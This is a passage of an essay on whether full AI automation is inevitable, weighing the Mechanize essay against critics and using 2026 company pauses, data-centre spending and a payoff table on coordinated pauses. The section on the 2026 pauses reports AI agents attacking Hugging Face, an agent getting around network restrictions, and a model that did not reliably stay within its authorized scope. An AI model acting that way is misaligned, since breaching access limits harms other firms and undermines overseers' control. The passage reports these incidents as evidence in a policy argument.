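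Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden because they need favourable answers to all three questions. If each answer had an 80 per cent chance of being right, and the answers were independent, the chance that all three were right would be about 51 per cent (0.8³). That is a good argument against certainty, but it weakens the Mechanize essay less than it might seem, because Barnett and colleagues don't need progress to accelerate. Their argument requires only that machines can eventually do every job and that competitors will use them, so slower progress would delay the outcome but not prevent it. Fisher and Severini also go too far in saying that the answers can't be settled scientifically, since researchers can test, one job at a time, whether a machine does the work as well as a person.

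Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, made a different objection to the Mechanize essay. He accepts that humanity currently coordinates poorly, but thinks it could improve, and that a better-coordinated civilization could choose among technologies. He describes a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless. So far he has described a possibility, and to turn it into a forecast he would need to show that coordination is improving faster than automation. But his objection exposes the essay's assumption that past failures to cooperate reflect a permanent limit.

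### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 AI companies provided evidence for both sides. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February it dropped that unconditional promise, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Dafoe's military-economic adaptationism would predict that even a company concerned enough about safety to make such a promise would weaken it under competitive pressure.

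Later in the year, however, companies stopped some of their work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. The same month, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI paused more training after another agent got around its network restrictions. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved a model it planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests.

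The pauses count against the idea that competition leaves a company no choice from week to week. They are weaker evidence that anyone can choose the long-run course of AI. Barnett and colleagues could call each one a barrier in the stream. The pauses were short or partial, and each company had a commercial reason to avoid another incident, since customers won't want an agent that breaks into other firms' computers.

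Spending on data centres supports their view more strongly. According to Tom's Hardware, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up from $410 billion the year before, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans again. The companies made most of these plans before the August pauses, so they aren't evidence of how investors reacted to the pauses. The spending still adds to what Hughes called momentum, because a firm that has paid for a data centre will want to use it. METR's November report also found that Anthropic was still developing models much faster than a year earlier.

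### What each company expects of the others

Investors pay for data centres years in advance partly because they expect rapid progress, and the computers they buy help to produce it. MacKenzie found the same pattern in missile guidance. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who expected runaway machine intelligence, argued in 1993 that people would do anything to gain its advantages first. Fisher and Severini argue that if human-level AI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was.

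Whether belief can have this effect depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two companies each decide whether to pause a dangerous project, and the outcomes are worth the following invented amounts to either of them:

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses | 10 | 0 |
| Company continues | 6 | 6 |

Each company gets 10 if both pause, nothing if it pauses alone, and 6 if it continues. If it thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 10*p* on average, so it will pause only if *p* is above 0.6. At 0.7, both companies pause. If a persuasive essay lowers both estimates to 0.5 without changing either company's preferences, both continue, and each takes the other's decision as proof that the essay was right.

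Now suppose continuing while the rival pauses is worth 12, because the company would capture the whole market. Each company then does better by continuing, whatever it expects its rival to do. Reassurance no longer helps, and only something that changes the payoffs, such as a law with heavy fines, will stop either company.

Belief in inevitability also affects people who work for these companies or might regulate them. Miessler (2026), in *There Is Only One Technology*, writes that AI became inevitable when somebody first tied a chipped stone to a stick, and says he likes the idea because it removes guilt and blame. *Sussex academics challenge tech‑driven futures in a UNESCO think‑piece* (University of Sussex, 2026) reports the view that the appearance of determinism suits those with the most power over technology. Both may be right about why the idea appeals to people, but that doesn't affect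 whether it is true. Drago objects that Mechanize would not need to recruit anyone if its goal were inevitable. But the company claims that people can still hasten automation, and recruiting them is consistent with that claim.

Better evidence would come from watching what competitors do when they can check on one another. If companies stop dangerous work once inspectors confirm that their rivals have stopped, and the pause lasts even though the work would still be profitable, then they had a choice but lacked assurance that others would stop too. If they look for ways around the agreement as soon as one of them sees a large enough gain, the essay's account of incentives is probably right. A failed pause among companies that couldn't check on one another would fit both explanations.

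Another comparison is between countries. Jedlička expects the European Union, China and the United States to take different paths, while Barnett and colleagues expect any nation that refuses AI to fall far behind. Researchers could choose a few jobs, such as nursing and teaching, and record every few years how much of the work machines do in each place and whether the stricter countries are growing poorer relative to the others. Both sides would have to say beforehand how large a difference they expect and by what year, because no result can disprove a long-run prediction that has no date.
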